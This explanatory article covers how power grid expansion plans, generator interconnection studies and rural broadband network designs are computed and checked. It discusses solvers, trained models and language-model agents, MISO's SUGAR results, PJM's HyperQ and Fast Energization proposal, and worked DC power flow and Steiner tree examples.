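# Oversight and verification of AI systems that plan and allocate communications and power infrastructure

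## What planning and allocation software decides, and what it means to check it

Power grids and communications networks are expensive, take years to build and serve many users, so somebody has to decide what to build and who may use it. *Planning* means deciding, months or years ahead, what network equipment to build or upgrade and where, such as a transmission line, a fibre route or a mobile mast. *Allocation* means deciding who receives a limited resource, such as grid capacity, a rural broadband subsidy or a band of radio spectrum. Engineers and regulators have used software for both for decades, and that software now includes neural networks that estimate how a grid will behave and language models that prepare and run engineering studies.

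Mistakes in these decisions usually harm the public, through bills, taxes or outages. *Verification* means checking a plan, a model or a network's settings against stated requirements, by calculation or proof. *Human oversight* means a person's ability to understand, reject, change or stop what an automated system proposes or does. Either can exist without the other. An engineer may have the authority to reject a plan she cannot check. A program may also confirm that a plan meets every requirement even though nobody had the chance to reject it.

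### One decision, from forecast to power line

In 2023 the Texas Legislature called for a plan to bring more electricity to the Permian Basin, the oil and gas region in West Texas. The Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state's regulator, gave the work to the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for about 90% of Texas demand. ERCOT's engineers had from January to July 2024 to do it.

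Such work starts with a model of the existing grid and a forecast of demand. *ERCOT Permian Basin Reliability Plan Study* (Li and Zuloaga, 2024) modelled 23,659 megawatts (MW) of demand in the region for 2030. Roughly half came from a forecast for oil and gas by the consultancy S&P Global, and the rest from the utilities' projections for other customers, mostly cryptocurrency miners, data centres and hydrogen plants. Texas law limited ERCOT's choice of figures by obliging it to plan for the load that the transmission utilities had reasonably determined.

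Machine learning plays a modest role at this stage. ERCOT forecasts with trained models, but the two tools in its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) predict battery charge and the consumption of large flexible loads no more than a week ahead. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and the District of Columbia, uses HyperQ, a tool built by Google's Tapestry, to pick out parts of developers' application documents for closer review. PJM (2026) calls HyperQ "AI-enabled" but does not state what type of model it contains.

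Next comes the proposal. Engineers sketch new lines, and a simulation program calculates the *power flow*, meaning the voltages and line loadings that follow from given generation and demand. The program repeats the calculation with one component missing each time, because planners apply the *N-1 criterion*: the grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. Where a line overloads, the engineers add or strengthen something and run the program again. ERCOT arrived at three alternative ways of bringing power into the region, at different voltages (in kilovolts, kV). Li and Zuloaga compared them for 2038:

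| | 345 kV | 500 kV | 765 kV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the reliability criteria | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Import paths | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| New right of way (miles) | 1,676 | 1,370 | 1,255 |
| Spare transfer capability under N-1 (MW) | 1,340 | 1,712 | 2,105 |
| Total cost, with local upgrades ($ billion) | 12.95 | 15.32 | 13.77 |

All three plans pass. The calculation rules out inadequate plans, but the choice among adequate ones depends on land, money and the value of spare capacity.

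The commission's own engineers focused on costs. The commission had never licensed a 765-kV line, so ERCOT had taken its 765-kV prices from a guide by MISO, another grid operator. Wagner and Poole (2025) report in *Staff recommendation on the voltage level for the import paths* that when the utilities supplied their own estimates, the figure for 765-kV substations rose from $1.4 billion to $2.3 billion, and the extra cost of 765-kV import paths over 345-kV ones rose from 18% to 22%. The staff also asked the utilities for commitment letters from equipment vendors and reconciled the confidential filings with ERCOT's totals.

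Other parties ran their own analyses. Oncor, a transmission utility, submitted a consultant's study estimating that the 765-kV option would add 4.4 gigawatts (GW) of load-serving capability, over 2 GW more than the 345-kV option. TEBA, a group of energy buyers, and its member Google sponsored a cost-benefit analysis by Siemens PTI that used a lower load forecast and also favoured 765 kV. A second model can expose an error in the first, so the agreement is some evidence for 765 kV. It would be stronger evidence if the sponsors had been neutral, since a utility and a large electricity consumer both have reasons to want a bigger grid. The Texas Public Policy Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, was more sceptical. After the decision, it had Energy Ventures Analysis model the wider 765-kV programme for Texas, and warned against shifting risk and cost onto the public.

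Henry's *Transmission Expansion for the Texas Interconnection* recounts that three commissioners approved the first 765-kV lines in Texas on 24 April 2025. They had a seven-page staff memo in front of them, and many of its numbers came from software.

A utility then needs a certificate for each line, and the commission has 180 days to process an application, according to ERCOT's *Permian Basin Reliability Plan Study Status Update* (2024). Power Technology reports that AEP Texas will build one of the three lines, Howard–Solstice. The utilities expect to finish all three by the end of 2031, but approval does not guarantee construction. POWER's *PJM’s First Reformed Queue Cycle Draws 811 Projects, 220 GW* reports that PJM has signed connection agreements for about 103 GW of generation since 2020, of which only 23 GW had entered service by this spring.

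Once a line is in service, other programs help operate the grid. ERCOT's dispatch program recalculates every five minutes how much each power station should produce, within the lines' limits.

### Solvers, trained models and language-model agents

The press calls most of the software in this chain AI, which tells a reader little about how a given tool can fail.

Power-flow software and ERCOT's dispatch program are *solvers*, which compute answers from explicit equations and limits without learning from examples. An engineer can check a solver's answer against the equations. The usual problem is that the calculation is correct but the inputs are wrong. ERCOT traced most pricing anomalies in its real-time market to erroneous input data for the dispatch program, and acknowledged that some errors could escape its rule-based checks for over six months. Solvers can also be slow. One of ERCOT's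 heavier calculations searches for the cheapest generation schedule that keeps the grid within its limits even after a failure, and it takes so much computing that ERCOT has to limit the scope of its real-time studies.

A *trained model* gets its behaviour from examples. Brookhaven National Laboratory is developing one, GridSearch, to screen thousands of possible connection points for data centres and other large loads. Hendrik Hamann, a chief AI scientist at Brookhaven, explained in R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS* that its underlying model learns directly how the grid's layout and demand relate to its electrical state, whereas a solver works through each scenario from the beginning. He put the gain in speed at up to 1,000-fold. This is the laboratory's own figure, and the article reports no error rate.

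The error rate matters because a trained model can return a wrong answer that looks just like a correct one, especially in conditions unlike those in its training data. According to guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber-security agencies, a model's accuracy may also decline as new data departs from its training data, which engineers call drift, and it is often hard to find out why a model gave a particular answer. Drift is a practical concern for grids because they change constantly. ERCOT expects to have to retune its models continuously.

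A *language-model agent* is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling other software. Duke Energy, an American utility, uses agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) in its interconnection studies, which analyse how a new generator or large consumer would affect the grid and which upgrades it would require. According to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*, the agents prepare data and run the study, conventional simulation software does the calculation, and engineers make the final decisions. AWS claims that data preparation now takes hours instead of about two weeks.

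Language models can fabricate plausible data, and developers usually build in some randomness, so the same request may produce different results. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. Duke's agents do not make such decisions. The more ordinary risk in an arrangement like Duke's is that an agent enters the wrong rating for a line. The solver's calculation would then be correct for that rating but wrong for the real grid, and an engineer who trusts the solver may never look at the input file.

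### Planning and live operation

People have much more time to catch an error in planning software than in operating software, though the two may use the same equations. PJM received 811 applications from new generation projects in its current round and accepted 715 for study, according to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026). By the end of September 617 remained, and the review is designed to take one to two years, according to PJM Inside Lines' *Over 600 Projects Enter Phase 1 of PJM’s New Interconnection Process* (2026). In that time engineers can ask for missing data, rerun a study or throw out a result, so a mistake found at this stage means some rework. The Texas commission used the same freedom when it approved the Permian plan in October 2024 but put off choosing the voltage until the following spring, by which time ERCOT had finished a statewide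 study.

After construction, however, a line in the wrong place stays there, and customers keep paying for it. Wagner and Poole note that a 765-kV system may outlast many of the power stations and customers it connects. Planners therefore look far ahead. The process that federal regulators accepted in March 2026 for the Southwest Power Pool, another regional grid operator, includes assessments 10 and 20 years out, according to Mondaq's *FERC Approves SPP's Consolidated Planning Process*.

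In live operation, by contrast, a bad change to a network's *configuration*, the settings that tell equipment how to route and filter traffic, can spread in seconds. Engineers can often undo it, but by then the outage has already happened. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with AI that acts directly on controls, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They suggest feeding recommendations from AI that only advises into the operator's existing procedure for approving changes. For systems that act, they want limits that bring in a person, and a way to fall back on conventional automation or manual control.

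Planners are under pressure to shorten their long reviews. According to the Energy Systems Integration Group, an industry body, transmission takes 5 to 10 years or more to plan, permit and build, while large customers want a connection within months or a few years (T&D World, *Grid Planning Gaps Reveal Bottlenecks That Transmission Planners Must Address*). More than 2,000 GW of generation and storage was waiting to connect in the United States at the end of 2025, and AWS argues that too few engineers are qualified to do the studies. Faster software could give those engineers more time to review each study, but it could equally give them more studies to review.

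### Power and communications

Grid operators depend on communications to know the state of the grid. ERCOT coordinates about 1,250 generating units and relies on constant measurements from the field. The networks that carry such measurements also need electricity.

Suppose a storm cuts the power to a rural district. The mobile masts there switch to batteries, which last a few hours. If the repair takes longer, the masts shut down, and the utility can no longer phone its crews or, where it relies on the same network, operate its switches remotely. That slows the repair and keeps the masts off longer. A grid planner who assumed working communications and a broadband planner who assumed working power could each have produced a plan that passed all its own tests.

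### What there is to check

Both of those planners did their arithmetic correctly, but their requirements left something out, and a check against the same requirements would have missed it. "Checking" an automated plan can mean any of three things, which require different methods.

Calculation can show whether a plan meets its requirements, regardless of whether an engineer or a language model proposed it. For example, anyone with the grid model and a separate power-flow program can test whether a proposed set of lines satisfies the N-1 criterion.

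**Are the data and the requirements right?** Calculation helps much less with this question. In 2021 ERCOT studied a 2030 case for the Permian region with 10,527 MW of demand. Three years later its figure for 2030 was 23,659 MW, according to ERCOT's *Permian Basin Reliability Plan Study Workshop* (2024). A power-flow program will run with either figure, so it can't show which is right. For Texas as a whole, ERCOT's *2024 Regional Transmission Plan (RTP) 345-kV Plan and Texas 765-kV Strategic Transmission* (2025) assumed a summer peak above 150 GW in 2030, including about 50 GW of growth in large loads, whereas the Siemens analysis for TEBA used 109 GW. Someone has to find out which of the expected customers have land, money and contracts to choose between such figures.

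Part of the question is a value judgment. Wagner and Poole acknowledge that their case for 765 kV assumes continued growth in demand, and that today's customers would pay for capacity that may benefit future customers. Whether that is fair is for a regulator to judge.

Whether a person can intervene depends on authority, information and time. The Texas commissioners had the legal power to refuse, worked-out alternatives, and several months. An operator watching software that acts within seconds may have the authority but little information or time. Intervening also takes skill. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need when it fails, and recommend training them to check its output against other evidence, such as separate voltage readings.

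## How power grid plans and connection studies are automated

In the power-flow calculation behind a grid plan, flows and voltages depend on each other, so a program has to guess a solution and correct it until the equations balance. On a heavily loaded network, they may never balance. Planners may also have thousands of possible failures to simulate, so they often begin with a simpler version of the calculation.

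### Power flow in a grid of three buses

Engineers call the simpler version linearised or *DC power flow*, although it describes alternating-current grids. It assumes that every point in the grid has its normal voltage, that lines lose no energy, and that the voltage waves at the two ends of a line are only slightly out of step. The flow on a line from bus i to bus j (a bus is a junction in the grid model) is then

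flow = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / x

where θ is an angle that measures the timing of the voltage wave at each bus, and x is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. These equations are linear, so a computer can solve them in one step, and doubling the power doubles every flow.

In a simple example, three identical lines join three buses in a triangle, and each line can carry 250 MW. A generator at bus 1 serves demand at bus 3, and power can flow there directly or through bus 2. The route through bus 2 has two lines, so it has twice the reactance and carries half as much power as the direct line. The direct line therefore carries two thirds of the total and reaches its 250 MW limit when bus 3 receives 375 MW. The longer route still has 125 MW of spare capacity at that point, but sending any more power from bus 1 to bus 3 would overload the direct line.

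If any one line fails, a single route remains, and it can carry 250 MW. Under the N-1 criterion, planners would therefore rate this grid at 250 MW, a third less than it could carry with all its lines in service.

The linear equations assume normal voltage, so they cannot be used to detect voltage problems. A line may be well below its limit while the voltage at its far end is too low for customers' equipment. Planners therefore recheck important results with the full AC equations.

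### Choosing what to build

Suppose that planners could add a second line along any side of the triangle. DC power flow gives these limits on what bus 3 can receive:

| New lines | All lines in service (MW) | Under N-1 (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 375 | 250 |
| Second line 1–3 | 625 | 375 |
| Second line 1–2 | 417 | 250 |
| Second lines 1–2 and 2–3 | 500 | 417 |

A second line between buses 1 and 2 adds no capacity under N-1, because there is still only one line between buses 2 and 3, and it becomes the bottleneck when the direct line from bus 1 to bus 3 fails.

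With three candidates there are eight possible plans, and an engineer can try them all. With 50 candidates there are more than a quadrillion. Planners can instead write the choice as an optimisation problem and give it to a solver. Each candidate line k has a cost cₖ and a variable yₖ, which is 1 if the plan includes the line and 0 if it does not. The solver has to

minimise Σ cₖyₖ + the cost of running the power stations

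while respecting the grid's physics and limits. At every bus, generation minus demand must equal the power that leaves over the lines. No line may exceed its limit, and existing lines must obey the flow equation above. For the flow fₖ on a candidate line with limit Fₖ, the usual formulation has two conditions:

|fₖ| ≤ Fₖyₖ

|fₖ − (θᵢ − θⱼ)/xₖ| ≤ M(1 − yₖ)

M is a very large number. If yₖ is 0, the first condition forces the flow to zero and the second has no effect. If yₖ is 1, the second condition makes the new line obey the same physics as the existing lines. To impose the N-1 criterion, planners add a copy of all the network conditions for each possible failure and keep the yₖ the same in every copy. Solvers discard large groups of plans without trying each one, and the same method gives an upper limit on how much cheaper any undiscovered plan could be.

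If each line costs $100 million and the forecast for bus 3 is 350 MW, the cheapest plan is a second line between buses 1 and 3. If the forecast is 400 MW, one new line is no longer enough, and any two of the three would work for $200 million. The extra 50 MW in the forecast changes the plan more than any refinement of the mathematics could. Because all three pairs cost the same, the solver's choice among them is arbitrary, but people who live near bus 2 might prefer one pair over another.

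American grid operators usually plan generation and transmission in sequence, according to *Coordinated vs. Sequential Transmission Planning* (2025). They first work out future power stations and storage as if the grid had no limits, an assumption known as a "copper plate". They then simulate those power stations on the existing grid and add lines where overloads appear. The first step can favour a cheap but remote power station whose new line costs more than the station saves. The paper describes a model that chooses generation, storage and lines together, and tests both approaches on a 20-zone model of the PJM region.

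### The steps of a connection study

An interconnection study is narrower than an expansion plan because the site and size of the new power station are already chosen. MISO, the grid operator for 15 central US states and Manitoba, groups applications into cycles and studies each cycle in three phases. Applicants must put up more money at each phase to remain in the cycle. MISO's Alyssa Hickey described this method in *i2X Studies, Tools, and Interconnection Consistency and Harmonization* (2026), a set of presentations for a US Department of Energy forum.

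MISO starts its connection studies from a planning model of the grid five years ahead. Its engineers remove cancelled projects and add earlier applicants' power plants, along with the upgrades those applicants must pay for. They then compare two versions of the model, one with the new applicants' plants switched off and one with them switched on. An error in the upgrades from one cycle of applications therefore carries over into the starting model for the next.

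The next step is to set the dispatch, which is how much each plant produces in the model. Generation has to match demand, so when new plants are added, others have to produce less. MISO sets new plants' output by fuel and season and scales down existing plants in the same part of its territory, though it has historically not reduced the output of nuclear plants. In answers that the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG) collected after the forum, ERCOT said that the summer case in its screening studies runs solar farms at 95% of their maximum and inland wind farms at 20%. The case with high renewable output and low demand runs solar at 50% and wind at 90%. Such percentages reflect a judgment about which hours are a concern, and they can determine whether a line overloads in the model.

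The software then simulates the failures on a list. ERCOT compiles its list from entries that transmission companies submit, and checks that every device in an entry exists in the grid model. It returns faulty entries for correction and leaves invalid ones out of the files it posts. These checks catch clerical errors, but a study that uses the posted files will not simulate a failure whose entry was left out until the company corrects it.

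For each overload, MISO proposes an upgrade, often together with the company that owns the line. Applicants may suggest alternatives, which MISO accepts if they meet the entry requirements and a simulation confirms that they eliminate the overload. In the 2025 cycle, applicants who proposed new lines or transformers also had to show that their proposal was better than MISO's.

MISO divides the cost of relieving an overloaded line among new plants according to the megawatts each would send over it. It takes each plant's highest figure, adds these figures together, and charges each plant in proportion to its share of the total.

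In the three-bus grid, suppose bus 1 already sends 200 MW to bus 3. Plant A would connect 150 MW at bus 1, plant B would connect 150 MW at bus 2, and strengthening line 1–3 would cost $30 million. With all lines in service, A would add 100 MW to line 1–3 and B would add 50 MW. If line 2–3 failed, all the output of both plants would flow over line 1–3. Each plant's largest contribution to the flow on that line is therefore 150 MW, so each pays $15 million.

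Suppose someone left the failure of line 2–3 off the list. A's worst figure would still be 150 MW, from the failure of line 1–2, but B's would fall to 50 MW. A's bill would become $22.5 million and B's $7.5 million. The missing entry would shift $7.5 million of the cost from B to A, even if every later calculation were correct.

When the full AC calculation doesn't reach a solution for a failure being studied, MISO divides the cost according to the loadings from a DC power flow calculation instead.

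The last step is often to redo the study because an applicant has withdrawn. If B withdraws, A faces the whole $30 million and may withdraw too. Vish Sankaran of Engie, a company that develops power stations, said that about 73% of MISO applicants have historically dropped out. He said a higher upgrade cost can push a project's electricity price above what its buyer will pay. Each restudy adds months. One Engie slide described a project from the 2020 cycle whose costs rose in a restudy because of a neighbouring grid's study that had not appeared in any earlier report. PJM also repeats its studies. The cover of its *Transition Cycle 1* (2026), a final system impact study, is marked "Final (Retool 2)".

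ERCOT avoids much of this work by studying each project separately and requiring only the local upgrades needed to connect it. If the wider grid is congested, ERCOT cuts the plant's output during operation, and the developer bears the loss. Engie estimated that more than 8 terawatt-hours of wind and solar output were lost this way in 2024.

### SUGAR at MISO

MISO has automated much of this sequence for Phase 1 with Pearl Street Technologies' software SUGAR (Suite of Unified Grid Analyses with Renewables). SUGAR is chiefly a power-flow solver. In written answers for an ESIG webinar, MISO and Pearl Street described the solver as SUGAR's own, with methods inspired by the simulation of integrated circuits. The software also combines MISO's data sets and selects upgrades by fixed rules, which the two organisations wrote and MISO published. They do not describe any part of SUGAR as learning from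 past studies. Pearl Street and MISO were already working together in 2020, when Bromberg, Pandey and colleagues applied the solver to models of a grid with much more renewable generation in a joint presentation, *Robust Solution of High Renewable Penetration Planning Cases in SUGAR*.

Westphal's *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation* (2025) describes the steps in a MISO connection study. The SUGAR software builds the models and checks them for common data errors, sets the dispatch, runs a DC analysis and verifies the results with AC power flow. It then selects upgrades, allocates their cost, adds them to the model and reruns it to confirm that the overloads are gone. MISO posts draft results, and applicants and line owners can respond before the final version.

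pv magazine's *Software will complete first-stage interconnection studies in one day, firm says* (2024) reported that Pearl Street's David Bromberg promised to cut a study of several months to a single day. In a test, MISO used Pearl Street's SUGAR software to repeat the first phase of its 2021 study cycle and finished in 10 days, compared with nearly two years originally.

MISO's figure of about 600 days for the original study is calendar time from the official start of Phase 1 to its final results, so it may include time spent waiting for data and corrections. It excludes Phase 2 and any restudy. The repeat study also had an advantage over a new one, because the engineers already knew which projects to include and what the earlier analysis had found.

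The other headline figure is a 99.2% match between SUGAR and the previous analysis. Westphal's slides show that this means SUGAR identified more than 99% of the constraints that MISO's existing software had identified. A constraint is a line or bus that would go outside its limits in some simulated condition. The figure does not measure agreement on which upgrades to build, what they would cost or who would pay. It also leaves out any extra constraints that only SUGAR flagged.

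The missing 0.8% could be harmless. If one program calculates a line's loading at 99.9% of its limit and another calculates 100.1%, only the second reports a constraint, but the difference would hardly matter to an engineer. Two programs may also reach different solutions when the grid is close to voltage collapse, or may represent a piece of equipment differently. One of them may also be wrong. The percentage doesn't show which of these explanations applies, and their consequences are very different. Suppose the old software had listed 1,000 constraints. Eight would be missing from SUGAR's list, and if one of those eight required a new line, it could matter more to an applicant than the other 992. Even a perfect match would not have exposed an error in the data that both programs used.

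A webinar participant asked about differences in upgrades, their costs and how those costs were divided. MISO answered with the 99.2% figure and invited applicants to report mismatches. A comparison of each applicant's bill under the two methods would have been more useful to applicants.

MISO then used SUGAR for live studies. It finished Phase 1 of the 2022 cycle in July 2025 and started the 2023 cycle in August. MISO (2026) told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, that its analytical technology was producing results in record time.

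The queue as a whole has not sped up to match. When Westphal spoke in October 2025, cycles were taking three to four years, compared with roughly one year under MISO's rules. By January 2026, the 2022 and 2023 cycles were behind schedule again, according to RTO Insider's *Suite of Unified Grid Analyses with Renewables (SUGAR)*. In June, Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues (2026) reported in *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report*, a review for the industry group Advanced Energy United, that MISO had announced more delays for all three cycles from 2021 to 2023. They concluded that late studies and restudies were still a problem despite the automation of Phase 1.

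Speeding up Phase 1 shortens only part of MISO's connection process, which is scheduled to take about 373 days: 100 for Phase 1, 105 for Phase 2, 60 for Phase 3 and 108 for negotiating the connection agreement. If Phase 1 took only 10 days, the process would still take 283. MISO had no plans to use SUGAR in the later phases, which add studies of the grid's stability in the seconds after a fault. Pearl Street does not automate those studies. MISO's idea is to use the time saved in Phase 1 for the later phases. Withdrawals also cause delays, since late dropouts from the 2019 to 2021 cycles forced restudies that held up everyone behind them.

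MISO has also capped new cycles at 50% of each region's peak demand, and the 2025 cycle drew about 78 GW, compared with about 170 GW in 2022. RTO Insider's *MISO Interconnection Process Working Group* reports that MISO declined to delay that cycle and clear the backlog first, as some stakeholders wanted. If the queue shortens over the next few years, it will be hard to tell how much is due to SUGAR and how much to the cap.

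### HyperQ and other tools

PJM is automating an earlier and simpler part of the work with HyperQ, a tool from Google's Tapestry. In the current round, known as Cycle 1, PJM describes HyperQ only as helping to review documents. This is much narrower than the language PJM (2025) used to announce the collaboration. The announcement described tools to "intelligently manage and optimize" the connection process, which might suggest software that decides who connects.

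PJM says an initial screening for the required technical information and deposits reduced 811 applications to 715 accepted projects. It does not say that HyperQ accepts or rejects applications, or that HyperQ calculates power flows. Such a tool would make different kinds of mistakes from SUGAR. It could overlook a missing document, which engineers might notice later when they lack the data, or it could send staff to check a section that has no errors.

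PJM expects HyperQ to reduce study times and has promised to evaluate its impact throughout Cycle 1, which PJM expects to complete in 2028. A useful evaluation would count the defects HyperQ missed and the false flags it raised, as well as the hours it saved.

In 2024, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) chose software from GridUnity to manage connection applications from start to finish. Campbell and colleagues report that SPP studied 340 GW in two years, and they credit both automation and a more efficient process. SPP is also changing what it has to calculate. Under its new planning process, it will build capacity ahead of applications and charge each new plant a fee per megawatt, plus the cost of any upgrades still needed at the plant's location. A predictable fee would spare developers some surprises from shared upgrade costs. As of June, however, SPP had not announced the amount, and a fee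 set too high could deter developers.

### The case for speed, and what developers want in return

David Rosner, a FERC commissioner, wrote to six grid operators to recommend automating their studies. His main evidence was MISO's test, which he said reached "largely similar results". He also cited claims that software can cut restudies from weeks or months to days or less, using Amazon Web Services' description of its own product as his example. If those claims hold up, the time saved on restudies may matter more than the time saved on first studies, because applicants withdraw so often. Rosner acknowledged that the technology was complex and the results early.

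RMI, a non-profit group, has recommended that PJM use software from suppliers such as Pearl Street and Nira Energy, which it said could complete studies in as little as ten days, according to pv magazine. The article also cites an estimate by the consultancy Grid Strategies that PJM's slow connection of new power stations would cost consumers up to $7 billion in 2026. Advanced Energy United, whose members would benefit from faster connections, sponsored that estimate. Whatever the exact figure, when supply is short, a power station can't lower bills while it waits two years for a study. Faster studies help only if the plants are then built, and in October 2025, 404 generating units in MISO, totaling 59.2 GW, had signed agreements but were not yet operating.

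Developers have mostly welcomed automation. Cody Doll of NextEra Energy Resources, a large developer, told FERC in 2024 that his company hoped MISO would integrate SUGAR fully, including for choosing upgrades and allocating costs. But developers want to be able to check the results before they commit money. According to Sankaran, a 200 MW project in MISO has to commit nearly $2 million before the first study results, and forfeits over 85% of that if it withdraws during the final negotiations. Further payments depend on the upgrade costs that the studies assign. Campbell and colleagues say automation can succeed only if its results are transparent and reproducible, because a developer who can't reproduce a result can't judge whether to pay or withdraw.

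MISO says its results are reproducible. It gives applicants the models, publishes the manuals and the rules for choosing upgrades, and says applicants can use SUGAR or any other suitable power-flow software. Reproducibility is reasonable to expect here because SUGAR is a solver that follows written rules. If a trained model proposed upgrades from past examples, its results would be much harder to reproduce without access to the model. The rules still leave room for judgment. MISO expects them to produce realistic upgrades in the "vast majority" of cases, and relies on its own engineers and the line owners to catch unrealistic ones.

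Many developers run "shadow studies", their own simulations of what the grid operator will find. MISO told ESIG that it knew of no discrepancies with applicants that it could not resolve, but that applicants generally do not share their shadow studies with it, so there may be discrepancies it never hears about.

Sankaran was less satisfied. He told the same forum that "AI-driven tools" deliver results faster, but that their accuracy is "a work in progress" and they need to get better at identifying realistic upgrades. He did not name the tools or give an error rate, so his remark can't be used as a measure of SUGAR's accuracy. However, it concerns the choice of upgrades, which the 99.2% match did not test.

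### PJM's proposal for a combined study

On 16 November 2026 PJM asked FERC to approve Fast Energization, a procedure under which it would study new power stations and large loads together and cut the time from two years to one. A large load is one of at least 50 MW at a single site, which includes most of the data centres PJM is worried about. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) mentions "next-generation technologies" among PJM's wider aims, but most of the time saved would come from reorganising the work. According to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, PJM would replace the three complete system impact studies it now carries out per cycle with two rounds of screening followed by a single full study. Developers would also have to show that their projects were ready, and put up money, earlier than they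 do now.

Studying the two together can avoid unnecessary upgrades. Suppose that bus 1 in the three-bus grid already sends its full 250 MW to bus 3. A new 100 MW power station at bus 1, studied alone, would need an upgrade. If a 100 MW data centre is connecting at the same bus, the flow to bus 3 need not change and the upgrade may be unnecessary. But each project's result then depends on the other, so if the data centre withdraws, the power station needs the upgrade after all.

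PJM also expects the combined study to show which upgrades the data centres cause, so that states and utilities can bill those customers directly. Cost allocation would then affect household bills more visibly than when only developers share the cost of an upgrade, and errors in it would concern more people.

The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told PJM's board in October that a combined process could become more complicated and cause longer delays, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*. Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, made a similar prediction for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association and called the proposed arrangement a "mega queue". Large electricity users have an interest in the outcome because they may have to pay a larger share of grid costs. But MISO's experience gives their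 objection some weight, because restudies after withdrawals have kept its cycles late even with a fast solver, and a combined study would link more projects. PJM hopes to address this with the early screening and stricter deposits, which are meant to remove doubtful projects before the full study begins.

PJM's filing was one of six responses to FERC's June orders, which required the regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large loads. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds that the responses use similar tools but differ by region on costs and on when a customer may have to reduce its consumption. PJM has asked for a decision within 120 days. Even with approval, it could not start the combined studies until Cycle 1 is far enough along, and it expects to open the first application window in late November 2027.

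## How broadband networks are designed and subsidies assigned

Broadband planners also decide which lines to build, but the physics is simpler than in a power grid. Electricity flows along all the available routes, whereas an optical fibre carries a home's traffic along the route engineers chose. Most homes need only one route to a *hub*, where the local network joins the wider one. Digging is usually the expensive part, and cables for many homes can share a trench, so planners try to dig as little as possible.

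### The shortest trench

Mathematicians call this the *Steiner tree problem*. The planner has a map of points joined by possible routes, each with a cost, and must find the cheapest set of routes that connects the hub and all the chosen homes. The network may pass through other points, such as road junctions, where that saves money. It never needs a loop, because removing one route from the loop would leave everyone connected. A network without loops is called a tree.

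Suppose two homes, A and B, are each 5 km by road from the hub. Two separate trenches would total 10 km. A road junction lies 3 km from the hub and 2.5 km from each home. One trench to the junction, with a branch to each home, would total 3 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 8 km. Each home's cable would be half a kilometre longer, but the 2 km reduction in trenching would save $60,000 at an illustrative price of $30,000 per km.

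The hard part is deciding which junctions to use. Once they are chosen, the planner can find the cheapest tree by starting at the hub and repeatedly adding the cheapest route to a point that is not yet connected. But the number of possible combinations doubles with each additional junction, as it does with each candidate power line, so 30 junctions allow more than a billion. The problem is *NP-hard*, which means no known method solves every case without the computing time growing explosively as the map gets bigger.

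Planners can give the problem to a solver as an integer program, with the same 1-or-0 variables as in the choice of new power lines. With a cost cₑ and a variable xₑ for each route e, the solver has to

minimise Σ cₑxₑ

under one kind of condition. For every group of points that includes the hub but leaves out at least one chosen home, the plan must contain at least one route leading out of the group. Together these conditions guarantee that every home has a path to the hub. There are far too many groups to list, so the software starts with a few and adds a condition whenever a draft plan leaves a home cut off. As with power lines, the solver can also limit how much cheaper any other plan could be, a figure known as the optimality gap.

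For larger areas, planners use *heuristics*, procedures that find good plans quickly but don't guarantee the best one. A crude heuristic ignores the junctions and joins the hub and homes by the cheapest direct routes. Mathematicians have proved that the resulting plan never costs more than twice as much as the best one. In the example, it costs 25% more than the best plan.

Bhaumik, Chuck and colleagues (2011), in *Energy-Efficient Design and Optimization of Wireline Access Networks*, tried both approaches on data from a large Indian operator. They were planning a mix of fibre and copper, so they also had to choose where to put the street cabinets that join the two. Their integer program could solve about one square kilometre of a semi-urban area, but not slightly larger areas. Their heuristic, which laid out a tree first and then placed cabinets along it, came very close to the optimum in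 the areas the integer program could solve, but larger areas had no known optimum to compare it with. Where existing copper lines fixed the routes, they could find the best cabinet sites exactly and quickly, so the difficulty came from choosing the layout. Computers and solvers have improved since 2011, but each extra junction still doubles the number of combinations.

### A home beyond the junction

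Now suppose the trench for A and B has funding, and a third home, C, lies 6 km beyond the junction. Connecting it would add 6 × $30,000 = $180,000. With the same construction cost, C gets fibre if the government will pay up to $200,000 for an additional home, but not if its limit is $100,000.

Planners can also build the limit into the optimisation, which turns it into a *prize-collecting Steiner tree* problem. The solver no longer has to connect every home. Instead it minimises

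trench cost + V × (number of homes left out)

where V is the value placed on connecting one home. If nothing has funding yet, the choice of V gives three different networks:

| V, value per home | Cheapest plan | Trench cost |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Connect nobody | $0 |
| $150,000 | Connect A and B | $240,000 |
| $200,000 | Connect A, B and C | $420,000 |

A perfect solver would return all three answers correctly. Somebody has to choose V, and that choice decides who gets fibre.

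Eligibility also depends on whether a cost limit applies to each home or to the project average. The network for all three homes costs an average of $140,000 per home, so under a $150,000 limit, C would qualify as part of a three-home project but not as a separate $180,000 addition. Whoever draws the project boundaries can therefore affect the result without changing the limit.

Osoro, Oughton and Kauker (2024), in *Geospatial sustainability assessment of universal Fiber-To-The-Neighborhood (FTTnb) broadband infrastructure strategies*, used the same kind of cut-off to design fibre networks for Sub-Saharan Africa. They set a minimum population density, assumed that satellites would serve everywhere below it, and then ran a spanning-tree method and a prize-collecting one. They estimated that the yearly cost per user is 12 to 90 times lower in the densest areas than in the sparsest, and that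 fibre to the neighbourhood is viable within ten years for areas where 48% of the population lives. All these design tools are solvers or heuristics with hand-written rules, not trained models.

### BEAD before June 2025

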